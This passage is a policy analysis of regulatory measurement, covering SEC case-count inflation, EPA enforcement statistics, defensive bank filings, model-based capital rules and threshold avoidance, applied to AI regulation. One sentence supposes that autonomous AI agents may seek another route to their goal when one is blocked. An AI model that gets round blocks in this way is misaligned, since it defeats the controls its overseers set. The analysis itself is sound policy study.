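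*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea that voters are myopic. Its surveys covered 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

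Respondents then judged governors running for re-election who had or had not increased spending on prevention or relief. In the question, the governor had paid for any increase by raising taxes and cutting other programmes. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

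These answers might not reflect how people would vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved 82% of the disaster prevention referendums that state legislatures put on general election ballots. In a similar period, they approved 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on those ballots. Only 11 were on prevention, however, so one more defeat would have lowered that approval rate to 73%. The results show that voters will often pay for prevention, but not that they prefer it to other things.

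The surveys are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's election results. Survey respondents knew what the governor had spent because the researchers told them, and referendum voters could read the proposal on the ballot. In an ordinary election, few people know whether the president has paid for a levee two counties away, so voters may well value prevention and still fail to reward it.

The surveys are harder to reconcile with the models built on distrust. When Gilens and colleagues offered the risk of corruption as a reason to prefer relief, respondents rated it only between fair and good, below several other reasons. They would probably have found it more persuasive if fear of diversion were driving their votes. But they were judging a hypothetical governor with no ties to the construction business, so the result weakens Gailmard and Patty's explanation without refuting it. In Georgia Tech's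 *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short told officials that they were wrong to expect punishment for spending on prevention, provided they explain why the project is needed and it has support from both parties. He also said the spending must not be wasteful, which implies that trust matters.

### Burst pipes in the newspaper

If lack of information is the problem, politicians should be more willing to invest in prevention when they know that voters will hear about the danger. Mullin and Hansen (2023), in *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure*, tested this on 657 elected city and county officials in the United States. Each official read about a plan to replace old water pipes after several had burst. The plan would raise the average household's water rates by a third. Just over half of the officials also read that the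 local newspaper had covered the burst pipes prominently. The officials then said how likely they were to support the plan.

Across all officials, news coverage raised support for replacing the pipes by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, just short of statistical significance. The effect was concentrated among those who had faced an opponent in their last election. In the main sample of 375 officials, coverage raised this group's support from 0.44 to 0.57, or from leaning against the plan to leaning in favour. Without the coverage, they were less willing to replace the pipes than officials who had run unopposed.

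That last comparison is the closest thing in this literature to direct evidence that elections discourage hidden prevention. All the officials had the same information about the pipes, but those with more to fear from voters were less willing to act on it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Mullin and Hansen could not assign opponents at random, and places with contested elections may differ in other ways, such as having better newspapers. The plan was also hypothetical, so officials risked nothing by supporting it.

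The experiment also shows that publicity about a danger can make a hidden remedy politically possible, which complicates the idea that elections favour visible precautions. New water pipes are as invisible as the old ones, but officials became willing to pay for them once the problem was visible.

But even a successful reform can lose votes. The economist Wayne Sandholtz studied a Liberian programme in which private operators ran some public schools. The government chose the schools at random, so he could compare the areas around them with similar areas elsewhere. Pupils in the reformed schools learned more, yet the governing party did worse near those schools at the next presidential election. The reform had antagonised teachers, who are influential in Liberian communities. AI companies are at least as well organised as those teachers, so making the benefits of AI regulation easier to see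 may not be enough if it burdens the companies.

### How much of this applies to AI

Most of the disaster evidence helps to explain how much prevention governments provide, whereas the claim about AI regulation is that they choose the wrong *kind*. Healy and Malhotra compared preparedness with relief, and the surveys mostly did the same. Mani and Mukand's model has the same limitation. Its voters judge results, and neither a public register of AI models nor better security for model weights produces a result that they can see. The model explains why a government might neglect AI safety in favour of jobs or roads, but not why it would prefer the register to better security. Only Bueno de Mesquita's model deals directly with visible and hidden forms of the same protection, so it matters how well its assumptions fit AI regulation.

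The assumption that outsiders cannot distinguish hidden effort from no effort fits AI safety well, especially inside companies. A developer might report that a fifth of its engineers work on safety when half of those engineers are making the product more reliable for paying customers. Politicians have less opportunity to divert money from AI safety than from a construction budget, but the model also works if they merely care less about the danger than voters do. Such a minister could let a government testing laboratory spend its time promoting the national AI industry, and few voters would know.

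Voters may have such suspicions, since most respondents in the September 2026 poll worried that AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm. People with that worry have good reason to want rules they can check. But the poll shows only that the public wants more protection, and gives little idea of whether people would prefer a register, an outside audit or stronger security. Most have probably never had to choose. A politician could satisfy that demand with any of the three.

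The assumption of a fixed budget fits AI regulation less well. In the toy example, every unit spent on visible protection is a unit lost to hidden protection. A register of models costs a government very little, and companies would normally pay for their own audits, so a visible rule need not take money from a useful hidden one. Other resources are scarce, though. A legislature may pass only one AI law in a session, and few people are qualified to examine an advanced model. Filling in forms creates as real a trade-off as the counterterrorism budget did if it takes engineers away from fixing security flaws, but almost none if a company's lawyers do it.

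Terrorists also switch tactics deliberately, and only some AI risks involve this kind of adaptation. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can look for a model that the rules do not cover, and a company can change how it builds a model so that they do not apply. Accidents are not deliberate, so a rule that stops a medical chatbot from recommending the wrong dose in one hospital does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. AI agents that act on their own may be more like the terrorists than the chatbot, because an agent may try another route to its goal when one is blocked.

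The model's most questionable assumption for AI is that visible measures are narrow and hidden ones general. This is reasonable for terrorism, where a metal detector protects aircraft but not trains, while a good informant may expose any kind of plot. For AI, the reverse is often true. A register can cover every use of every advanced model, but protecting the weights, which is hidden, guards only against theft and does nothing about a model that is dangerous in its owner's hands. An attacker's ability to switch is therefore an argument against narrow measures, whether or not the public can see them. If visible measures are not generally the narrower ones, the case for expecting too many of them in AI rests mainly on distrust, and the toy example suggests that the distrust must be severe to justify a large shift.

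Severe distrust is plausible where companies work in secret and earn more by moving faster. Voters who feel it have a reason to support even a mediocre register, and a government that overruled them would have to show that it was carrying out an alternative they couldn't see. The officials in Mullin and Hansen's study found that easier after the newspaper reported the burst pipes. The equivalent for AI might be a public account of a theft that almost succeeded, which a legislator could cite when asking for money for precautions the public won't see.

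## How agencies come to count inspections and cases

Legislators see little of an agency's daily work. They meet its officials at hearings and read its budget request once a year. A member who wants to know whether the agency spent last year's money well will probably ask how many inspections it carried out and whether that number has risen. An official who can report an increase has an easier hearing than one who must explain that the best possible result was that no harm occurred.

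In the United States, the numbers of inspections and cases that an agency reports can affect its budget. The legal scholar Urska Velikonja writes in *Reporting Agency Performance* (2016) that several laws require federal agencies to report on their performance and authorise Congress to cut the funding of those that miss their targets. She argues that agencies respond by reporting flawed statistics to protect their ability to keep enforcing the law. Officials who care about results can also have this motive.

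### Work and results that managers can observe

In *Bureaucracy* (2000), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. This gives four types:

| | Results are observable | Results are hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is observable** | Production agency (tax collection) | Procedural agency (workplace safety inspection) |
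| **Work is hard to observe** | Craft agency (an army at war) | Coping agency (a school) |

Public agencies differ in how easily they can observe their staff's work and its results. A tax office can count both the returns its clerks process and the money it collects. A workplace safety agency knows that its inspectors visited a factory, but it cannot easily tell whether the visit prevented an injury. Generals cannot watch every unit in a battle, but they soon learn who won. A head teacher sees little of what happens in each classroom and cannot tell how much a teacher contributed to a pupil's later success.

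Managers in a procedural agency tend to focus on whether staff followed the procedure, because they can check that. Managers in a coping agency look for some part of the work they can measure. A police chief who cannot tell whether a patrol kept the peace can still count traffic tickets.

An AI regulator could be either procedural or coping, depending on what its staff do. If they collect safety plans and check that no section is missing, their managers can easily observe the work but not its effect on risk. If they judge whether a company's tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, a manager could check that judgement only by repeating much of the work. The same law might support both jobs, and a manager who wants control over a coping agency has a reason to make it procedural, even without pressure from voters or politicians. The manager could do this by having staff check whether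 the company submitted its test results instead of whether the tests were any good.

### Case counts at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, reported a record 755 enforcement actions and $4.16 billion in ordered penalties in fiscal year 2014. It called this a very strong year, and its chair cited the enforcement figures to Congress when asking for a larger budget. Velikonja reviewed 15 years of the agency's cases and found that its core enforcement had not increased between 2002 and 2014.

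Much of the apparent growth came from counting the same misconduct more than once. If a broker defrauded clients, the SEC might sue him, then open a separate proceeding to bar him from the industry, and count both. These repeat proceedings grew from 23% to 34% of all actions over the period Velikonja studied. In fiscal year 2010, they made up 69 of the 144 actions that the SEC reported for violations in the sale of new securities. The penalty totals also included fines that the SEC had waived because the defendant could not pay.

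The repeat proceedings had some value, since barring a dishonest broker may protect his future clients better than fining him does. But Congress could not tell from the total whether the SEC was pursuing more wrongdoers or opening more proceedings against each one.

Velikonja also found a shift toward strict-liability violations, which are easier to prosecute because the SEC does not have to prove intent. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this shift if Congress rewarded every case equally, since a simple case adds as much to the count as a complicated fraud case. The shift is weaker evidence about the SEC's motive, because the agency might have had other reasons for wanting those cases.

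The timing of SEC cases provides better evidence. The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September, and there is no obvious reason for fraud cases to cluster around that date. Yet *The SEC's September Enforcement Spike* (2022), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog of a study by three accounting professors, reports that 17% of more than 12,000 SEC enforcement filings from fiscal years 2000 to 2020 were from September, about twice the average for other months. It describes how staff did this with a fixed budget. They brought forward some cases that they might otherwise have filed in the autumn, which probably did little harm. They also chose easier cases and seem to have accepted lighter settlements. Half of September's cases alleged a breach of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, compared with 55% in the rest of the year, and 71% were already settled when filed, compared with 66%.

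These differences are modest, and every office is busy before a deadline. In the full study, *The SEC's September Spike*, Donelson, Kubic and Toynbee tried to rule out ordinary workflow and limited resources as explanations. They also found that the September rush was larger in years when the SEC was already ahead of the previous year's count. Staff who were catching up would have rushed more when they were behind, so the pattern looks more like an attempt to beat the previous year's number.

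In 2018, the heads of the SEC's enforcement division made much the same criticism of case counts, writing that the raw number of cases "cannot adequately measure the effectiveness of an enforcement program". The agency now publishes a breakdown that lets readers make some of Velikonja's corrections. Its 456 actions in fiscal year 2025 included 303 standalone cases and 69 repeat proceedings. The other 84 were over late filings, according to *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. When it announced these results, the SEC (2026) accused its previous leaders of misusing resources to "run up numbers".

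The count fell again in fiscal year 2026, to 348 actions, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026). The SEC again stressed that case numbers are an incomplete measure, as Law360 reported in *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. This argument is as sound as it was in 2018, although an agency with a falling count has an obvious reason to make it. The September rush has continued despite the change of attitude. The Brattle Group, a consultancy, estimated that the SEC filed 308 actions in fiscal year 2026, and it counted 99 of them in September, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026). That is almost a third of the year's cases, though a single year may have been unusual.

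Velikonja considered the SEC's reporting more transparent than that of its peers. For example, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, reported that it cooperated with criminal prosecutors and other agencies in 100% of its investigations, but it had left out every investigation in which it had not cooperated.

### Pounds of pollution

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) seems to do better, because it reports a result as well as its activity. Alongside its inspections, cases and penalties, it publishes how many pounds of pollution its enforcement will reduce, treat or eliminate.

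This figure is a forecast, however. *Environmental Enforcement* (GAO, 2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the EPA estimated how much pollution each violator would cut after coming into compliance, and that the EPA's reports did not make clear that the cuts had yet to happen. The EPA also reported the penalties that courts and officials had imposed, including $227 million (in 2008 dollars) from three uncontested cases in which it did not expect the government to collect the money.

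Other errors made the EPA look worse than it was. It counted only one year of each pollution cut, even if the cut would last for decades, and left out the share of penalties that went to the states. So the statistics were poor measures of what the EPA had achieved rather than simply propaganda, and correcting them could have raised or lowered the totals.

Some of the EPA's work hardly appeared in its statistics. In 2018, the agency began to put more emphasis on helping companies comply, for example through training. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (2020) reports that the EPA did not require staff to record this help and that its regional offices recorded warning letters inconsistently. EPA headquarters assessed the regional offices, which received more than 70% of the enforcement budget, mainly through meetings and videoconferences. It kept no record of the outcomes, so it could not show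 how well it had assessed them. If Congress had asked what the new approach was achieving, the EPA could have offered little evidence beyond the numbers it already collected.

### The EPA's "strongest" results

In March 2026, the EPA announced its strongest enforcement and compliance results in years. The claim rested largely on the 2,127 civil cases it concluded in fiscal year 2025, the most in nine years. These figures are from the tables in the EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026):

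| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 8,611 | 8,296 |
| Civil cases concluded | 1,851 | 2,127 |
| Orders to comply, issued by the EPA | 707 | 971 |
| Penalty orders, issued by the EPA | 1,084 | 1,107 |
| Court cases | 60 | 49 |
| Pollution to be cut (millions of pounds) | 323 | 116 |

The EPA concluded 276 more cases than in the previous year. Orders to comply, which it can issue without going to court, account for 264 of the increase. Court cases, which it generally reserves for more serious matters, fell to their lowest number in ten years. More than 300 of the year's cases concerned the inventories that water systems must submit to identify lead pipes. These cases may do a lot of good, because a city cannot replace lead pipes until it knows where they are, but each adds one to the total, as a lawsuit against a refinery would.

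The drop in pollution cuts is harder to interpret. The total exceeded 250 million pounds in every year from 2016 to 2021. Compared with those years, 2024 was ordinary and 2025 was low. But the totals for 2022 and 2023, at 95 million and 104 million pounds, were lower than the total for 2025. A few large cases can dominate any of these totals. One settlement, with the truck maker Hino Motors, made up 69% of the civil penalties in 2025.

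The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a group of researchers who track the EPA, published a line-by-line rebuttal, *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* (Sellers, Nost and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked at 947 air pollution cases that the agency concluded in President Trump's first year back in office, and found that in 87% of them the inspection had taken place before he returned. They also found that his EPA started more administrative cases than Biden's had in its last year (1,823 against 1,246), but imposed no penalty in 71% of those it both started and settled, compared with 18% under Biden. They were wrong to write that the annual report gave no figures for court cases, since the report's tables list all 49.

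Stoll and Fredrickson (2026), two members of the same group, pointed out in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* that the EPA had compared itself with a run of weak years. They reported that seven of 24 enforcement measures were at their lowest in 20 years. New court cases fell especially sharply. The Justice Department filed 16 civil complaints for the EPA in 2025, 76% fewer than in Biden's first year, according to an analysis covered in Reuters' *US environmental enforcement by Trump's EPA drops to record low* (2026).

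The critics have the stronger argument because they compared like periods and looked at what the cases contained. But both sides were measuring outputs, and they used case counts because the EPA publishes them. The EPA could reply that an order without a fine, issued quickly, gets a leaking tank repaired sooner than two years of litigation would. Only measurements at the tanks could show whether that is true.

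### Why pollution fell while enforcement declined

The EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the agency's monitoring, enforcement actions and enforcement results generally declined from fiscal year 2006 to 2018, as did its enforcement funding and staff. American air became cleaner over the same period, but that doesn't show that the inspections had no effect.

Better explanations are that power companies closed coal plants and burned more gas, which was cheaper, and that drivers replaced old cars with new ones that had to meet stricter standards. Those standards are also regulation, but they work mainly through the design of the car, so the EPA's inspection count would not reflect them. State agencies also carry out much of the enforcement.

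Inspections seem to reduce pollution at the plants inspected. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) followed American plants over time and found that they cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. Pollution would therefore probably have fallen further if the EPA had kept up its inspections. We can't tell how much further from the national trend, because fuel prices and new cars also had large effects on pollution.

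### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a regulator carries out more inspections. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2014), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution control board from 2009 to 2011. They selected 960 highly polluting plants and randomly assigned 481 of them to receive more inspections. The rules already required frequent inspections, but the board was short of staff and carried out only about half of them.

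The researchers funded additional inspection teams, each with a recently retired scientist and a serving engineer. Every morning, a team received a random list of plants from the treatment group to visit. The board's regular staff continued to inspect whichever plants they chose, in both groups. (The researchers were also testing a reform of private auditors at some of the same plants.)

The programme was a success by the board's usual measures. Plants in the treatment group received 3.24 inspections a year, compared with 1.40 in the other group, and inspectors cited them for violations more than twice as often.

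The researchers sent independent teams, mostly from local universities, to measure pollution at the plants. In the comparison group, 61% of readings met the legal standard. The treatment group's share was about 4 percentage points higher, an increase just short of conventional statistical significance. Its average pollution was slightly lower, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

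The extra, random inspections mostly found smaller violations, for which the board did little beyond sending letters. It rarely imposed severe penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, unless the plant's pollution was at least five times the standard. Despite the extra inspections, it found 35 such plants in the treatment group and 33 in the comparison group. Its staff apparently already knew where most of the worst polluters were, and they visited some of them as often as nine times a year. The plants that did clean up tended to be only slightly over the limit.

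In the 2018 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues used the experimental results to model how the board chose which plants to inspect. In simulations, inspections of plants the board chose cut about three times as much pollution as the same number of random inspections. A law requiring an equal number of visits to every plant would have been fairer and easier to check, but much less effective.

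This is the most relevant evidence on the second part of the claim about AI regulation, that agencies report activity in place of results, because it shows how far apart the two can be. But it has several limitations:

- The threefold difference is an estimate from a model, since the researchers did not randomly assign plants to the board's own judgement.
- The pollution measurements are imprecise, so the extra inspections may have reduced average pollution by a worthwhile amount that the study could not detect.
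- The result depends on how the board punished violations. A regulator that fined plants for small breaches might have gained much more from the random visits.
- The board's information about pollution was poor. Its judgement was better than a random list, but the model suggests that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

Discretion also requires some trust in inspectors, because one who can choose which plants to visit can avoid a friend's. A random list prevents that. Statistical targeting may offer some of the advantages of both discretion and random selection. According to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2017), the American workplace safety agency could prevent 66% more injuries at the sites it inspects, at no extra cost, by using a machine learning model to choose the sites where a visit would help most. But the model relies on records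 of past injuries, and no equivalent record exists for the most serious harms from AI.

### An AI regulator's annual report

An AI regulator under the same pressures would probably report how many models companies had registered, how many safety plans and incident reports it had received, how many audits were complete and how much it had imposed in fines. Most of these numbers would rise as the industry grew, whatever the regulator did. If the number of registered models doubled in a year, for example, that would be mainly because companies had released more models. The number of incident reports would depend on how cautious companies were as well as on how much went wrong, so it would be as hard to interpret as the number of suspicious payments that banks report.

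An AI regulator's enforcement counts would be even less reliable than the SEC's, because so few companies train the most advanced models. Suppose the regulator brings four cases a year on average. Even if its effort and the companies' behaviour never changed, the yearly count would vary by chance, falling between one and eight in about 96% of years. A minister could announce that enforcement had doubled, or an opponent that it had collapsed, when the count had changed only by chance. Total fines would depend almost entirely on whether that year's cases included a large company.

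The regulator could report more informative numbers, such as how many serious flaws it found that companies then fixed, counting a flaw as fixed only when a second test could no longer reproduce it. This is closer to an outcome than the number of tests, but staff could inflate it by hunting for trivial flaws, so the report would have to describe how serious each one was. The regulator could also report how often it found a danger that the company's own tests had missed. If that happened often, the public would know to put less confidence in the companies' safety plans.

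Random checks would be useful here, even though they did little to reduce pollution in Gujarat. They are an inefficient way to catch the worst offenders but a good way to estimate how common a problem is. An AI regulator could randomly select a few dozen of the safety claims companies made that year, repeat the tests behind them and publish the share that held up. It could then use its own judgement to assign the rest of its staff. The Gujarat researchers obtained their pollution readings partly because the board promised the plants that it would not use the results against them. An AI regulator might get better access by making a similar promise, with an exception for urgent dangers, but it would have to leave some violations unpunished.

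Such a report would take far more work than a list of totals, and an agency that produced one voluntarily might only help its critics. Velikonja proposes that someone outside the agency choose what it measures, and that Congress stop threatening to cut budgets because enforcement fluctuates from year to year. Both changes would suit an AI regulator. Without them, its staff would have good reason to spend the last month of the fiscal year on checks that are easy to count, such as whether every safety plan has the right number of sections.

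## How firms respond when a rule turns on a number or a filing

If a regulator checks only that a safety plan has the right number of sections, a company can pass by adding a section. Rules based on a number or a filing let companies comply without doing much about the harm the rules are meant to prevent. Companies can file so many reports that the useful ones get lost, change little besides the quantity the regulator measures, or stay just below the threshold where a rule starts to apply.

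All of this falls under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy in 1975, when he argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something.

Goodhart's law leaves open how much damage follows from pursuing a measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the result depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. If very large gaps between measure and goal are fairly common, the highest scores tend to come from the cases with the largest gaps, and pursuing those scores can be worse than doing nothing. The French tax on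 doors and windows, which damaged peasants' health, is an example of the strong form.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. They must also file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks as though it may involve a crime. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, which makes them available to investigators. The cash rule requires no judgement, but the suspicious activity rule depends entirely on it, because the government left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not learn exactly what to avoid.

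A bank can face a heavy fine for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but no fine for reporting an innocent one. Előd Takáts (2006) worked out how a sensible bank responds to these penalties in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*.

Suppose an ordinary-looking transfer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being money laundering, and if it is, the government has a 1 in 20 chance of finding out. With a fine of $10 million, leaving the transfer unreported costs the bank $500 on average. A report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, which costs, say, $100, so the bank files one even though it believes the transfer is almost certainly innocent. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost of not reporting is only $50, and the bank reports only transfers it finds more suspicious.

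A fine of zero would not work either, because the bank would stop monitoring its customers. In Takáts's model, successful prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and then fall. When the fine is so high that the bank reports everything, prosecutions drop to the level they would be at with no reports, because the reports no longer help investigators tell suspicious customers from the rest.

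A second invented example shows the loss from the investigators' side. Suppose they have time to read 200 reports a year:

- A bank that files 200 reports, of which 80 are true cases, gives them 80 cases.
- A bank that files 2,000 reports, of which 95 are true cases, gives them about 10, because they can read only a tenth of the pile.

The second bank noticed more crime, but its reports were nearly useless, assuming that investigators cannot tell which to read first. Takáts likewise assumes that a short form cannot convey how suspicious the bank is. If the bank could mark its 200 strongest reports and investigators trusted the marks, most of the loss would disappear.

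Takáts also concluded that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when laundering does more harm, which already raises the bank's risk of being fined. If the government uncovers one case in five instead of one in twenty, the $1 million fine in the example costs the bank $200 on average, and the bank goes back to reporting everything. Raising fines after a terrorist attack, as the United States did after 2001, may therefore make the reports worse.

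The American figures fit this account. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported conduct whether or not it was suspicious. But prosecutors had other priorities after September 2001, and national totals are not enough to establish that diluted reports caused the decline.

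Evidence from Italy, however, suggests that pressure on banks can produce useful information. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, studied banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be partly because an inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only the failure to report it.

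### What investigators do with the reports

Filing has continued to grow. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports that year, more of each than in any of the previous three years. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, gives a lower count of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year, still a record. Banks have good reason to worry about FinCEN's penalties, which totalled $35 million in 2004 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

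Most cash reports go unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The number of reports is high partly because the Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation since setting it in 1972. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports.

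Yet the investigators who use the reports want to keep them. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, according to the agency's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). About two thirds of the investigations they opened had a main subject who appeared in a cash report, and 46% involved a cash report for less than $20,000, which a higher threshold might have eliminated.

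Searches are an output, and an agency defending a useful database has good reason to count them. The share of investigations that began with a filing, 11.7%, is more informative. Of those investigations, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, so cash reports started only about 1% of all investigations.

Both sides can be right, because investigators use the reports in two ways. When they read the reports as tips, the reports compete for attention, and Takáts's argument applies. When they search the reports by name once they have a suspect, extra reports hardly get in the way, and an unread one costs the government little. It still costs the bank something and takes some privacy from innocent customers. The tax investigators seem to use cash reports almost entirely for these searches. That is a reasonable case for collecting them, but it means that the number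 of filings is a very poor measure of how much crime the system catches.

### FinCEN's proposal of April 2026

FinCEN has proposed a rule to reduce banks' fear of penalties. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the rule would separate the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme from its day-to-day operation. If a bank had designed its programme properly, FinCEN would generally not take enforcement action unless the bank had a "significant or systemic" failure in running it. Banks could move staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones, and examiners and auditors could not substitute their own judgement for a bank's reasonable one. When deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had given investigators highly useful information. Bank supervisors would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action.

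This proposal resembles one of Takáts's remedies, a "safe harbour" in which banks that report well need not worry about fines for a time. It leaves out another, a fee for each report, which would make banks consider how a weak report takes attention from stronger ones. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that only the incentive remained. A properly designed programme must have written controls, independent testing, a compliance officer in the United States and staff training. An examiner can check much of that on paper, so some banks may perfect the paperwork to gain the proposed protection.

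The rule was still a proposal on 26 October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), although the Federal Reserve had by then proposed a matching one. If FinCEN adopts its rule unchanged, it will take effect 12 months after the final version appears, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026). In November FinCEN made a separate proposal that would, among other things, permanently free banks from collecting the same details about a company's owners each time the company opens another account. The law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) saw "little value" in that repetition.

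### Risk estimates that banks make themselves

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do. Regulators require more of it for riskier loans, so they need a measure of risk. Under the older international rules, a typical loan to a company needed capital of 8%, or €80,000 on a €1 million loan. This was crude, because a loan to a failing shipyard needed as much capital as a loan to a thriving one.

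From 2007, Germany let banks use their own statistical models instead. A bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. If the model halved the weight on that €1 million loan, the bank needed only €40,000 of capital. In principle, this tracked risk much more closely than a flat 8%.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2014) compares loans under the old system and the new model-based one, which was possible because banks moved their loans to the new system at different times. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new system had lower risk weights than the others, but borrowers defaulted on them more often and the banks lost more money on them.

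The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and understated it to their regulator. Without that evidence, the low risk estimates could have been honest mistakes, particularly if statisticians had built the models on data from good years. Behn and colleagues also found that the large banks that adopted the models needed less capital and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not. They conclude that simpler rules may work better when complex ones are too hard to police.

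This result suggests that replacing a crude proxy with a more sophisticated one may not solve the problem. The flat 8% was a poor measure of risk, but a bank could not lower it by adjusting a model.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

Some American air quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a public schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap was widest when pollution was high and a city was in danger of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to coordinate the temporary improvement.

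The average difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was small, at 1.6%, according to an Economist article reposted on Slashdot as *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon*. The article also reports that after officials retired a monitor, pollution on the former monitoring days rose to match the other days, which is hard to explain unless monitoring had been holding it down. An average for a whole area can hide much larger changes at a single plant. The American Economic Association, summarising Zou's work, notes that the places with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of mining and wood product manufacturing.

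The monitors measured the right thing accurately, but they failed because polluters knew the monitoring schedule and polluted less on those days. Daily readings would fix this, as would readings on random days, which would be cheaper.

### Staying under the line

Any threshold gives people near it a reason to stay on the side with fewer requirements. Money launderers split large sums into deposits of slightly less than $10,000, a practice called smurfing. The authorities responded by making banks add up each customer's cash for the day and by treating the splitting itself as suspicious, so a clumsy attempt to avoid one rule can attract attention under another. Transactions just below the threshold made up almost 9% of the suspicions banks reported in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars.

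The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, tied many of a bank's duties to its total assets. At $10 billion, a bank came under the new consumer protection bureau, and a cap roughly halved what it could charge shops for debit card payments. At $50 billion, it faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and annual stress tests by the Federal Reserve. A bank with $49 billion in assets that made another $2 billion in loans would take on the costs of these stricter rules for its entire business.

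The economists Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson found that, after the act, banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly than other banks. New York Community Bancorp, for example, spent several years with assets of around $49 billion, selling loans to keep its four-quarter average below $50 billion. In 2015 it agreed to buy another bank, Astoria. The purchase would have taken it well above $50 billion in one step and spread the cost of the new rules over a larger business, but the two companies later abandoned the merger.

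If large banks endanger the financial system because of their size, a bank that stops growing to stay below an asset threshold has done what the rule intended. Bricking up a window to avoid the window tax, by contrast, did nothing for the treasury or the peasant. But size is only one source of danger, and supervisors look less closely at a risky bank that is below the threshold.

Firms can also try to change the threshold. The banking industry lobbied for years to raise its $50 billion threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, while allowing the Federal Reserve to apply some of the rules to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had argued for the change, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It collapsed the following March after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw.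 In its review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser rules, along with the bank's managers and the supervisors, who had noticed serious weaknesses but acted too slowly. The old threshold might not have saved the bank, because stress tests at the time focused on recessions in which interest rates fall.

Both banks reported their total assets accurately throughout, and nobody accused either of misstating them. Auditors check that figure, and regulators see it every quarter. AI laws based on training compute create similar thresholds.

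### Sulphur dioxide and the acid rain programme

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which forms acid rain and fine particles that damage people's lungs. The United States has tried to control it with two measures, which had very different results.

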